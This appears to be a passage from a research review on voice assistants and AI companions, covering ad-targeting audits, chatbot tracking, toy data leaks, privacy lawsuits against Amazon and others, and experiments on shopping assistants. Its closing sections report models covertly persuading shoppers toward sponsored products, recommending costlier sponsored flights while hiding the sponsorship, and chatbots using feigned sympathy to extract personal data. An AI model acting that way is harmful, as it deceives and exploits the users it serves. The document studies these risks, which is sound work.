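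| Category of skills | Median bid, compared with control | Mean bid, compared with control | Statistically significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets and animals | 5.2 times | 1.5 times | Yes |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.0 times | 2.1 times | Yes |
| Connected car | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 times | 1.3 times | Yes |
| Navigation and trip planning | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
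| Fashion and style | 3.0 times | 2.6 times | Yes |
| Smart home | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | No |
| Wine and beverages | 2.2 times | 2.0 times | No |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | No |

The paper's summary reports bids up to 30 times higher, a figure that compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid. The typical bid for that account was about twice the control's, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

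The comparison depends heavily on one control account, which might have attracted low bids for some unrelated reason. But the accounts received similar bids after the researchers installed the skills, and the gap appeared only after they gave spoken commands. This is fairly good evidence that the commands affected the bids.

Iqbal and colleagues also requested the data Amazon held on each account. Amazon had recorded interests in fashion and beauty products for the fashion account. Some of the ads from Amazon also seemed to match the skills. Only the health account, which had a skill about essential oils, received an ad for them, though only once.

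The researchers also found that 41 advertisers synced their cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, with Amazon. This means they matched their own codes for a browser with Amazon's. The advertisers also synced with 247 other companies. This allowed the companies to combine what they knew about the same person, but the researchers could not see whether any information from the Echo passed between them.

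Companies that synced with Amazon bid more for most of the accounts, which Iqbal and colleagues treat as a sign of possible data sharing. But these companies' average bid was also about three times as high as other advertisers' for the control account, whose Echo had received no spoken commands, so they may simply have bid more in general.

The audit did not find that Amazon used the audio itself for advertising. It could detect only the effects of using skills, such as which skill someone had opened. Its results are also dated, because it tested fourth-generation Echos before Alexa+ existed. After the researchers released an early version of the paper, Amazon updated its privacy pages to disclose that it uses Alexa interactions to target ads.

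### Profiles from three voice assistants

A later study, *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024), tested what the makers of Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri themselves recorded about people who didn't use skills. The researchers played recorded questions and commands to the assistants, running 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries over 20 months. They then checked, mostly through data requests under privacy laws, which interests or personal characteristics each company had assigned to the accounts.

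Every Alexa account that gave shopping-related commands, such as adding pet supplies to a list, received the expected interest label, after about eight days on average. None of the accounts that asked only general questions about the same subjects received one. Shopping on Amazon's website produced the same labels in about the same time, so shopping through Alexa seems to have revealed roughly as much as shopping on the website.

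Google labelled 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners without children, and 194 as having a moderately high income, before anyone had spoken. When the researchers asked questions that a renter might ask, Google changed the label to "renter" for 8 out of 10 accounts. Questions about raising children never changed the label for people without children. The researchers found no labels based on Siri use.

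Opting out worked on both Alexa and Google. After the researchers turned off personalised ads, Amazon's recommendations became generic and Google's labels disappeared. The labels did not return when the researchers turned personalisation back on.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because companies may keep profiles that they don't disclose. It is encouraging for companion products that ordinary questions to Alexa led to no visible advertising labels, but this was before Alexa+, which remembers preferences mentioned in conversation. In Amazon's example, Alexa may use a person's taste for Thai food when it suggests restaurants. Nobody has repeated the experiment to see whether such remarks now also lead to advertising labels.

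### Tracking on chatbot websites

In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues examined the websites of 20 popular chatbots (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026). They created a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the data their browser sent. Seventeen of the 20 sites shared information with at least one outside company.

The sites differed widely in what they shared. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay service, which records what appears on a page, including any chatbot conversation, so that the site's owner can see how people use it. The three sites also sent the user's name and email address, because these appeared on the page.

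More commonly, sites shared the conversation's web address or identifying code, which 15 of them sent to advertising, analytics or social media companies. The code doesn't reveal what anyone said, but the recipient can use it to tell when later data comes from the same conversation. If the address is open to the public, the recipient can also read the conversation.

Character.ai and PolyBuzz, two of the companion apps discussed earlier, were among the 20. Both sent outside companies the conversation's web address, along with a cookie that helps Meta recognise the browser. Character.ai also sent users' email addresses to companies that monitor errors and test new features. The researchers did not see either app send the text of the conversation to outsiders.

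The three sites that contacted no outside companies were Meta AI, Google's Gemini and Duck.ai. For Meta AI and Gemini, this is weak evidence of privacy, because Meta and Google run their own advertising businesses. Meta, for example, can use conversations with its AI to choose ads without sending those conversations to another company. Duck.ai's maker removes users' IP addresses before forwarding their questions to AI companies.

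Jazlan and colleagues found no text, conversation codes or user identities going to outsiders from chats in private mode, which some sites offered but Character.ai and PolyBuzz did not. The study covered one short conversation per site and mode and did not test phone apps, so it can't show everything these services share. It also can't show what the recipients did with the data. For example, an error-monitoring company may use an email address only to trace a fault.

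### Leaks from toys

Companies can also expose data by accident. In January 2026, Wired reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had found a flaw in the website for Bondu, one of the plush toys that Common Sense Media tested. Anyone with a Google account could log in and read children's conversations with their toys, along with details such as the children's names and birth dates. The company confirmed that more than 50,000 transcripts had been accessible. It closed the site within minutes of hearing from the researchers and said it had found no sign that anyone else had viewed the data.

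Toys leaked recordings before they ran on language models. In 2017, a security researcher revealed that the maker of CloudPets, stuffed animals that carried voice messages between parents and children, had left a database open on the internet. The database contained details of more than 800,000 accounts and gave access to over two million recordings.

Both companies had stored a large amount of what children said and protected it badly, so this could happen without either company selling data. An AI toy's transcripts can be especially revealing, because the toy asks questions and the child answers as if to a friend.

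### Whether attachment makes people disclose more

People who feel close to a companion say they tell it more. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, most of whom mainly used Replika. Several began with basic facts and confided more as the companion came to seem human, especially when it remembered earlier conversations. One user found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like a "very intelligent box", than with a companion that seemed to have an identity.

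Many of the users trusted the companion more than the company that ran it. They liked that it would never gossip to their friends or judge them. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it held too many. This makes sense for someone who values the relationship, because without those conversations the companion could no longer draw on what they had told it.

The same people often withheld personal details. Some used false names or a separate email address, and several refused to share photographs. One user felt safe sharing any text because it couldn't "really be traced back to me". That was probably too optimistic, because a company can link the text to the account's email address, and a long series of messages about someone's job, town and family may identify them without a name.

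Attachment doesn't guarantee that users will accept data collection. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) analysed 2,909 Reddit posts from companion-app communities. Some people likened their chats to a diary and objected to companies using them for training. One person who admitted to being "very addicted" planned to leave if the app asked for identity documents. Another had deleted an account after finding that the companion had stored details of a traumatic experience. The researchers searched for posts about privacy, so the sample can't show how common these views are among users.

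Neither study establishes that attachment causes disclosure. Confiding in someone also builds closeness, so disclosure may cause attachment, and loneliness could increase both. The year-long survey of Character.ai users by Zhang and colleagues can't separate these explanations either.

Experiments offer better evidence about friendly behaviour, which is only part of attachment. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, in which chatbots instructed to extract personal information obtained more of it than ordinary ones did. The most effective approach was to offer sympathy and relatable stories while asking about the person. This also made people less aware of the risk than more direct questioning did.

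Many companion products already behave this way, whether or not their makers want the data. But the trial showed that a sympathetic chatbot can draw out information from people who have barely used it, and it did not test the effect of a long relationship. To test attachment, researchers could randomly assign people to warmer or colder versions of a companion for several weeks, as Kirk and colleagues did, and count the sensitive details they reveal. The researchers would also need to ask participants whether they later regretted sharing those details, since someone who confides more may be getting the support they wanted.

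## Smart speaker privacy disputes and what they decided

Since 2019, voice assistants have led to several large legal disputes in the United States over what companies record and how they use it. Most have been about whether the company told people what it was doing and whether they agreed to it, rather than whether the practice benefited them.

### Children's recordings

In May 2023, the US Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for keeping children's Alexa recordings too long and failing to delete data when parents asked. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which held their names, birth dates and genders, according to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023).

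The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act allows a company to keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for. By default, Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts forever, even if the child had not used Alexa for years. Amazon gave three reasons: to respond to children's commands, to let parents review old recordings and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that responding takes a few seconds and that the other two purposes don't require keeping recordings forever. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were valuable for training Alexa.

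The government also accused Amazon of breaking its promises about deletion. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and used it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen along with the "play" button, so the parent had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had it. In February 2018, Amazon discovered that it was also failing to delete some of the Alexa app location data that users had asked it to delete. It wrongly treated the problem as fixed that October and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

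Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had consulted the FTC before offering Alexa to children, required verifiable consent from parents and showed children no interest-based ads in its Amazon Kids service. It also said it kept recordings until parents deleted them, partly so that parents could see how their children used Alexa. That is a fair reason to keep last month's recordings, but it doesn't justify keeping a transcript that the parent has tried to delete and can no longer see.

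The two sides settled for $25 million, and Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The government put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of sales. It came to about $31 for each child's profile.

The deletion terms may matter more than the civil penalty. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, requires Amazon to delete a child's information once the profile has gone unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it. Amazon must also honour deletion requests, and it may not use deleted data to build or improve anything.

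When the FTC announced the case, Samuel Levine, who ran its consumer protection bureau, said that the law does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The settlement stops Amazon from training on recordings after they are deleted, but Amazon may keep using any model or other tool it made before it processed the deletion, including one that learned from a child's voice. The settlement also sets no time limit on keeping recordings from profiles that children still use.

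### Voice data and advertising

James Gray and Scott Horton, two Alexa owners, sued Amazon in 2022 for using voice data to target ads. They said Amazon had told news organisations that it did not do this. MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting* reports that Amazon, responding to a research paper, said ordering paper towels through Alexa is like ordering them on its website, and that the record of the purchase may inform the ads a customer sees. That statement and the earlier denial could both be true if Amazon uses the purchase record and not the audio. The courts did not decide whether this was the case, because they dismissed the lawsuit even after assuming that everything the owners alleged was true.

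A district judge dismissed Gray and Horton's lawsuit against Amazon in January 2023, and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel affirmed the dismissal in *Gray v. Amazon.com* (2024). Gray and Horton had accepted Alexa's terms of use, which incorporated Amazon's general Privacy Notice. The panel held that the notice made it "sufficiently clear" that Amazon would use voice data for targeted advertising. Because Amazon had disclosed the practice, the two men could not reasonably expect privacy from it.

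Amazon's statements to the press did not support Gray and Horton's consumer protection claim either. Washington's law requires plaintiffs to show that they would not have been harmed without the deception, and the two had not claimed to have seen or heard the statements before they sued. They also relied on a state law against using a person's voice in advertising without permission, but the Ninth Circuit read that law as covering a recognisable voice in an advertisement, not the use of a customer's words to choose which advertisement to show.

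Gray and Horton asked for a new hearing, arguing that no document in their agreement said Amazon might use Alexa recordings for targeted ads. They warned that the ruling could encourage companies to write only vague disclosures. The court turned them down, according to MediaPost's *Court Turns Away Amazon Users In Battle Over Ad Targeting*.

Their warning has some merit. An Alexa owner who wanted to know about advertising had to follow the Alexa terms to a notice covering all of Amazon. After the Echo audit, Amazon added a direct statement on the subject to its Alexa privacy pages, which suggests that it could have been plainer from the start. The appeals ruling is non-precedential, so later courts need not follow it, but the judge in the largest Alexa case relied on the same reasoning.

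### Accidental recording

Kaeli Garner and other Alexa users sued Amazon in June 2021 over false wakes. Some had registered a device themselves, while others lived with one that someone else had registered. Amazon (2021) argued that people who registered a device had expressly consented to recording, that its terms disclosed that it kept recordings, and that all the plaintiffs had implicitly consented.

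Judge Robert Lasnik partly agreed. In May 2022 he dismissed the registered users' claims under wiretap laws, which forbid intercepting conversations without consent, because they had consented when they signed up (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reported the ruling). The users could still argue that Amazon had broken Washington's consumer protection law by deceiving them about what it did with the recordings.

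On July 7, 2025, Lasnik certified a nationwide class of registered users for that claim, which ConsumerAffairs put at tens of millions of people. Certification allows one case to decide every member's claim, but it is not a ruling that the claim is valid. Lasnik refused to certify classes of unregistered users because they had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person (MLex, *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon*, 2025). Amazon asked an appeals court to review the registered users' class, and questioned whether it included people with no right to sue (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit to Review Alexa Privacy Damages Class*, 2025).

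The class claim lasted less than nine months. On March 31, 2026, Lasnik, writing for the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, went through the practices that the plaintiffs called deceptive:

| What the plaintiffs objected to | Lasnik's view |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon did not disclose false wakes or how often they happen | Not deceptive. Amazon disclosed false wakes during registration and told customers nothing misleading about their frequency. |
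| Alexa sends a moment of sound from before the wake word | Not deceptive. Amazon's FAQ pages had explained this since 2014. |
| Amazon kept, used and sometimes reviewed recordings from false wakes | Assumed misleading for part of the period. The FAQ pages had explained this since at least 2019. |
| Amazon kept data indefinitely and used it for services other than Alexa | Not deceptive. Amazon had said that it kept the data and used it to improve its services, without limiting this to Alexa. |
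| Amazon did not always delete audio on request, and kept transcripts | Assumed misleading. |
| Hundreds of employees had access to the data | Not deceptive. The plaintiffs pointed to no statement about security that this contradicted. |

Lasnik assumed, without deciding, that Amazon had misled people, because the plaintiffs' claim failed anyway. Amazon had undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the false wakes from their accounts, and none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete a recording. Their remaining complaint was that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying for it. Lasnik assumed that this was a real injury too, but the plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading. The wording therefore could not have caused their loss, and he dismissed the claim.

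Under this reasoning, documents that a customer never read can help Amazon's defence but can't support the customer's claim. Suppose a customer buys an Echo and never opens the FAQ pages. If the pages describe false wakes accurately, that counts in Amazon's favour, because the legal test is the overall impression that the available information would give a reasonable consumer. If the pages are misleading about deletion, the customer can't complain, because they never read them. Each rule makes sense by itself, since a company shouldn't be liable for hiding something it explained clearly in public, and a person who never saw a promise didn't buy the speaker because of it. But together the rules leave very little protection for people who don't read the documents.

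The government's 2023 case included the same practice of keeping transcripts, but the government could sue over a misleading promise about deletion without having to show that a parent had bought an Echo because of that promise.

### People who never agreed to the terms

Lasnik let some of the wiretap claims go ahead. Under Amazon's terms, whoever registers a device accepts the terms on behalf of everyone who uses it. Lasnik rejected this, reasoning that using an appliance somebody else bought doesn't make a person party to the buyer's contract.

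One plaintiff, Michael McNealy, lost because he was bound by his wife's agreement. They had bought the device together, and he had authorised her to set it up for them both. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had also set up their device, but Amazon couldn't show that she had authorised him to agree to anything for her.

Tesoriero had consented to the recording of her commands, because Alexa can't carry out a command without recording it. During a false wake, however, she was talking to another person in her own home and believed no technology was involved. Lasnik allowed her claim under Washington law only for recordings made before she joined the lawsuit in 2021. He treated her as having consented to later recordings because she knew about false wakes by then and kept living with the device.

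Amazon argued that recordings from false wakes are too short or garbled to count as private conversations. Judge Lasnik saw some merit in this but said that somebody would have to examine the recordings one by one. A federal wiretap claim also requires the interception to be intentional. False wakes are accidental, but Amazon knew they would happen when it sold the speakers. Lasnik left the question of intent for trial.

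Only three people, Tesoriero and one user each in Florida and Maryland, still have claims in a case that once covered tens of millions. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lasnik to reinstate the class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed false wakes. Amazon opposed the request on May 15, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. As of mid-June, Law360 had reported no decision.

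The case has already made public information that Amazon had not disclosed, including the false-wake rate, which comes from its records. In September 2024 Lasnik also ordered Amazon to hand back business and strategy documents that it had improperly tried to withhold as confidential legal advice.

### Settlements by Google and Apple

Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million to smartphone users who accused it of recording private conversations after Google Assistant misheard its wake phrase, and of using the recordings to target ads. The settlement covers people who have bought Google devices or been recorded by mistake since May 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). It needed a judge's approval, and the users' lawyers could ask for up to a third of the money, which would leave about $45 million. Apple reached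 a similar settlement over Siri for $95 million in December 2024.

Google denied wrongdoing and said that it settled to avoid the risk, cost and uncertainty of further litigation. Neither the settlements nor their size establishes that phones eavesdrop to choose ads. A user who talks about running shoes and then sees an ad for them may also have searched for them, or may notice only the one ad in fifty that matches the conversation. The experiments with Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri described earlier used deliberate questions and commands, so they don't settle the matter either.

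Google paid to settle, and two months later Amazon defeated the main claim against it. That doesn't mean Google would have won, because the cases involved different disclosures and laws. A company facing millions of claimants may also sensibly pay to avoid even a small chance of losing.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Amazon's largest potential liability comes from an Illinois law on biometric data, which includes voiceprints. Before collecting a person's voiceprint, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. The law sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, so plaintiffs don't have to work out what a voiceprint is worth.

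The dispute is over Voice ID, which Amazon introduced in 2017 to let Alexa tell household members apart. Users read several phrases aloud so that Alexa can learn their voices. Amazon asked them for permission to "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs say this was not enough because the request never mentioned a voiceprint or biometric information. They also accuse Amazon of profiting from the data and disclosing it without consent.

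Amazon denies the allegations and argues that a Voice ID is not a voiceprint as the law defines it. Its position on consent is also stronger here than in the false-wake case, because someone who reads phrases aloud to teach a speaker their voice must realise that the speaker will store something about it. The plaintiffs reply that Illinois requires specific information, and that a general idea of what is happening isn't enough.

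In November 2025 a federal judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint on or after June 27, 2014. According to Duane Morris, Amazon has acknowledged that roughly 1.18 million people billed in Illinois signed up for the feature from 2017 to 2023. At one violation each, the damages would come to:

1,180,000 × $1,000 = $1.18 billion if Amazon was negligent

1,180,000 × $5,000 = $5.9 billion if it was reckless or acted intentionally

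The lower figure is 47 times the penalty in the children's case. Amazon may win, and a settlement would probably cost much less than either figure. Amazon also argues that the law doesn't protect people who were outside Illinois when they enrolled.

According to Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, a mediation in February did not produce a settlement, and the two sides scheduled another for October 29. They had not settled as of October 7. In March 2026, an appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class.

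If the plaintiffs win, the judgment could be enormous without making Voice ID any better or worse for its users. Amazon could meet the law's notice and release requirements by adding a clearer explanation and a consent form to the existing feature.

### Why disclosure decides so much

Other technology companies have won in the same way. In March 2024 an appeals court rejected claims that Google had wrongly collected data about people's use of other companies' apps on Android phones, because Google's privacy policy disclosed the collection. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Data Privacy Claims Based on Disclosure* (2024) calls disclosure "almost always a key question" when companies ask courts to dismiss such cases. In September 2026 a California judge dismissed a suit accusing Meta of secretly capturing voiceprints. The user had agreed to Meta's use of personal data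 when signing up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

There is a good argument for deciding cases this way, because people want different things from a speaker. Some like it when an order for paper towels leads to an offer on cleaning products, and others find this creepy. A rule that requires honest disclosure lets them choose, whereas a rule that requires every practice to benefit users would leave judges to decide what people ought to want. Lasnik also found that Amazon's FAQ pages were easy to find and clearly written for consumers.

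The weakness of relying on disclosure is that a company can fully disclose a practice that still works against the person who agreed to it. Suppose someone tells a companion product about a painful divorce, and the company uses the conversation to sell them things. Under the reasoning in *Gray*, a complaint would probably fail if the privacy notice covered this use, even if the person gained nothing from it. Companies may set stricter rules for themselves, as Meta does for conversations about health, but they can change those rules.

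Some legal tests in the US go beyond whether a company disclosed what it does. The children's privacy law lets companies keep children's data only if doing so is reasonably necessary, so a company couldn't make it legal to keep children's recordings forever just by saying so in a notice. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test comes much closer to measuring whether a practice serves the user. The government accused Amazon of unfairness in 2023, but Amazon settled, so no court applied the test to Alexa.

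Emotional attachment played no part in the legal reasoning. The *Gray* and *Garner* rulings don't mention it, and the claims in the other cases concerned recording, retention, advertising and consent. The closest reference is in the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, where Tessa Gorman, the acting US attorney in Seattle, said that some parents might want to keep their children's recordings "for sentimental reasons". Her remark was about parents' feelings for the recordings rather than children's feelings for Alexa. Tesoriero had set up Alexa to address her in a certain way, but Lasnik considered this only as possible evidence that she knew it was recording her.

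A future plaintiff could try to raise attachment under Washington's overall-impression test, arguing that a product that acts like a confidant misleads people about who receives what they say, even if its privacy notice is accurate. The company would presumably answer that the notice disclosed who receives it. The Amazon cases all began before Alexa+ gave the assistant a fuller personality, and none of the plaintiffs made this argument in court.

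## How assistants steer what people buy

Someone who asks an assistant which kettle to buy gives it some influence over the purchase. Steering means using that influence to move the choice toward products that earn the company money. An assistant can steer by naming only a few options, by listing sponsored products (those someone has paid to have shown or recommended) first, or by arguing for sponsored products. Arguing has had by far the largest effect in experiments. There is much less evidence on whether arguing works better when people are fond of the assistant.

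### Fewer options

A search on Amazon's website shows about 50 products, while Amazon's shopping assistant names about five in each reply, according to Workflow Labs research cited in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026). A short list saves the shopper time, but a product that the assistant leaves out will probably not sell in that conversation. A speaker without a screen can present even fewer products, because people don't want to listen to a long list.

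Amazon has given one sign that people rely on such lists. When it made Alexa+ free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States on August 19, 2026, it said that customers were choosing the assistant's top suggestion over 40% more than they did with the old Alexa. It didn't give the starting rate, the period or the method, so the figure could mean a rise from 10% of the time to over 14%, or from 50% to over 70%.

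Amazon probably meant a rate, but it didn't say so, and its statement could instead describe the number of times people take the top suggestion. Amazon also said that people talk to Alexa+ on Fire TV nearly twice as much as they talked to its predecessor. Suppose a household used to make 100 searches a month and took the top suggestion in 20 of them. If it now makes 200 searches and takes the top suggestion in 28, it picks that suggestion 40% more often, but its acceptance rate has fallen from 20% to 14%.

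A clear rise in the rate wouldn't be evidence of steering either, because people should accept the top suggestion more often if the suggestions have improved. The figure is also about what people chose to watch on television, which often costs nothing extra. To detect steering, outsiders would need to know how often the top suggestion was also the one that earned Amazon the most.

Amazon has since brought the short list to text messages. In May 2026 it merged Alexa+ with an older shopping assistant, Rufus, to form Alexa for Shopping, which began taking orders by text on November 6. *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a small group of invited customers can message a contact called "Alexa Shopping", and that Amazon planned to add millions more within weeks. A customer can write that the dog food has run out and a sister's birthday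 is coming up, and the assistant suggests products, adds them to a cart and buys them.

Shopping with Alexa by text message is convenient because the customer never has to open the shop. But a text message has room for only a few products, and the customer doesn't see the ones Alexa leaves out. Amazon has not said whether advertising will appear in these conversations. People who join the waiting list also sign up for Amazon's marketing texts.

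### Sponsored products at the top

Most assistants that carry advertising keep it separate from their answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) compares companies' official statements about their assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping feature | Relation to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads on the free and cheapest plans | Below the answer |
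| Microsoft Copilot | Ads that draw on the whole conversation, with a line explaining the connection | Below the answer |
| Google AI Overviews | Search and shopping ads | Above, below or, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | Help with finding products | No paid placement disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings and checkout | Sellers can't pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | Its maker, Anthropic, promises that advertisers won't influence answers |

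These are the companies' own descriptions, and the formats have kept changing. Google now also shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. In one conversation on November 6, carousels of sponsored phones and phone cases followed two answers. Ads have appeared as late as the fourth follow-up question (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*). By then a shopper has usually said a lot about what they want.

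Amazon also sells conversational advertising outside its own shop. In June, it added prompts that start a conversation to display ads on other websites (MediaPost, *Amazon Drives Conversations Through AI Ads Across Open Web*, 2026). By September, it was running a US pilot that sells advertisers space in ChatGPT (Adams, *Amazon pilots ad services in ChatGPT*, 2026). Amazon can therefore earn money from shopping conversations in another company's assistant.

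Another new Amazon ad format lets companies give Amazon's AI information about their products, according to Sostav.ru's *Amazon запускает новый рекламный формат* (2026). This could improve answers, since a manufacturer knows whether its kettle fits a given base. But if the assistant repeats what an advertiser supplied, a label below the answer no longer separates the advertising from the advice.

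Position may also matter when the assistant does the choosing. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a study of language models as travel assistants, found that smaller models strongly favoured whichever option came first. Larger models still had this bias, but it was much weaker. The study also found that hints that a user likes expensive options could push models to extreme choices. An agent that runs on a small model might therefore buy whatever a shop lists first, even if nobody told it to favour sponsored goods.

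### Arguing for the sponsored product

Language models are about as persuasive as people. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites a 2023 review of 121 randomised trials and a later review of eight studies, and neither found a clear overall difference. A good salesperson can talk to a few dozen customers a day, while a model can talk to millions.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 and then chose between two products. The assistant subtly favoured one of them. About 36% of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% did not notice any steering. The effect was smaller but still significant among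 those who did notice. The purchases were hypothetical, and offering only two products made steering easier.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more realistic test with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the rest. About 200 out of 1,000 people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book.

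The table shows the results per 1,000 shoppers. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across people.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Shoppers per 1,000 who chose one | Detection score (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 224 | 2.9 |
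| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 268 | 3.6 |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 612 | 17.9 |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 555 | 35.1 |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 407 | 9.5 |

Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page had no clear effect. Of every 1,000 shoppers, 224 chose a sponsored book, which is not significantly more than the 200 expected by chance. Moving from search to neutral chat made no significant difference either. When the model was told to persuade, 344 more shoppers per 1,000 chose a sponsored book than in neutral chat. The five models did not differ significantly.

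Salvi and colleagues also found that the models praised sponsored books lavishly, tied them to the shopper's tastes and gave them about 67 more words than other books. The models added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. They rarely made things up. Conversations were most likely to end in a sponsored choice when the model played down the alternatives. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that playing down worked better than praise. But it would be harder to spot than excessive praise, because shoppers have little reason to be suspicious of a dull description of a book they have never heard of.

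Only 22% of shoppers who talked to the persuading model reported any bias, and 15% did when the model hid the promotion. Those who noticed bias usually named the promoted books correctly. The detection score was low even with labels, perhaps because shoppers who had been told about the promotion did not consider it bias.

With labels, sponsored choices fell from 612 to 555 per 1,000, a smaller difference than might be expected. The fall was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The data fit anything from no reduction to about 125 fewer sponsored choices per 1,000. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the groups with and without labels took part in separate studies, two weeks apart.

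### Whether people stood by their choice

At the end, shoppers could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and let them choose again. Among those who had talked to a persuading model, about 50 fewer people per 1,000 kept their book, though most of those who had first chosen to keep it did so again.

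Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had created real conviction. But the figures cover everyone in each group, including people whose book nobody had promoted. If 35% of the 612 shoppers with sponsored books first kept them, that would be 214 people. If all 50 who changed their minds were among those 214, nearly a quarter of them gave up their book on learning about the sponsorship. The true share may be smaller, but the published averages don't rule this out.

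The $1 offer also shows how little most people cared about the book. The average price in the catalogue was $7.40, yet about two-thirds took the dollar, and in a pilot almost everyone took $2. The experiment therefore measured how easily a model can sway a weak preference. Someone choosing a car seat for a baby would presumably be harder to sway. But households buy many things, such as paper towels, as casually as these people chose a book.

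Participants in the experiment didn't pay for the books and lost nothing by choosing a sponsored one. They had a single session, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, though a careful shopper might have caught the bias that way. The large effects came only from models that the researchers had told to persuade. None of the companies that Qiu and Mei examined disclosed giving its assistant such an instruction, and several promised the opposite. The results show how much a company could gain by breaking that promise and how few customers would notice.

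### A flight at twice the price

The sponsored books were as good a deal as the others. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the sponsored product is clearly worse for the user. They gave 23 models the role of a travel-booking assistant and suggested, without insisting, that the models favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700.

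Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen-3 Next in 70%. The rate was 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The companies have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

Models recommended the expensive flight to users who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poor. This difference spares some poorer users the extra expense, but it also means that a model may give someone worse advice because they can afford it. A companion product would often have information about its user's finances, since the user may have mentioned a promotion, a new house or an overdue bill.

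In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. But when a model mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had recommended sponsored flights relatively rarely, hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship.

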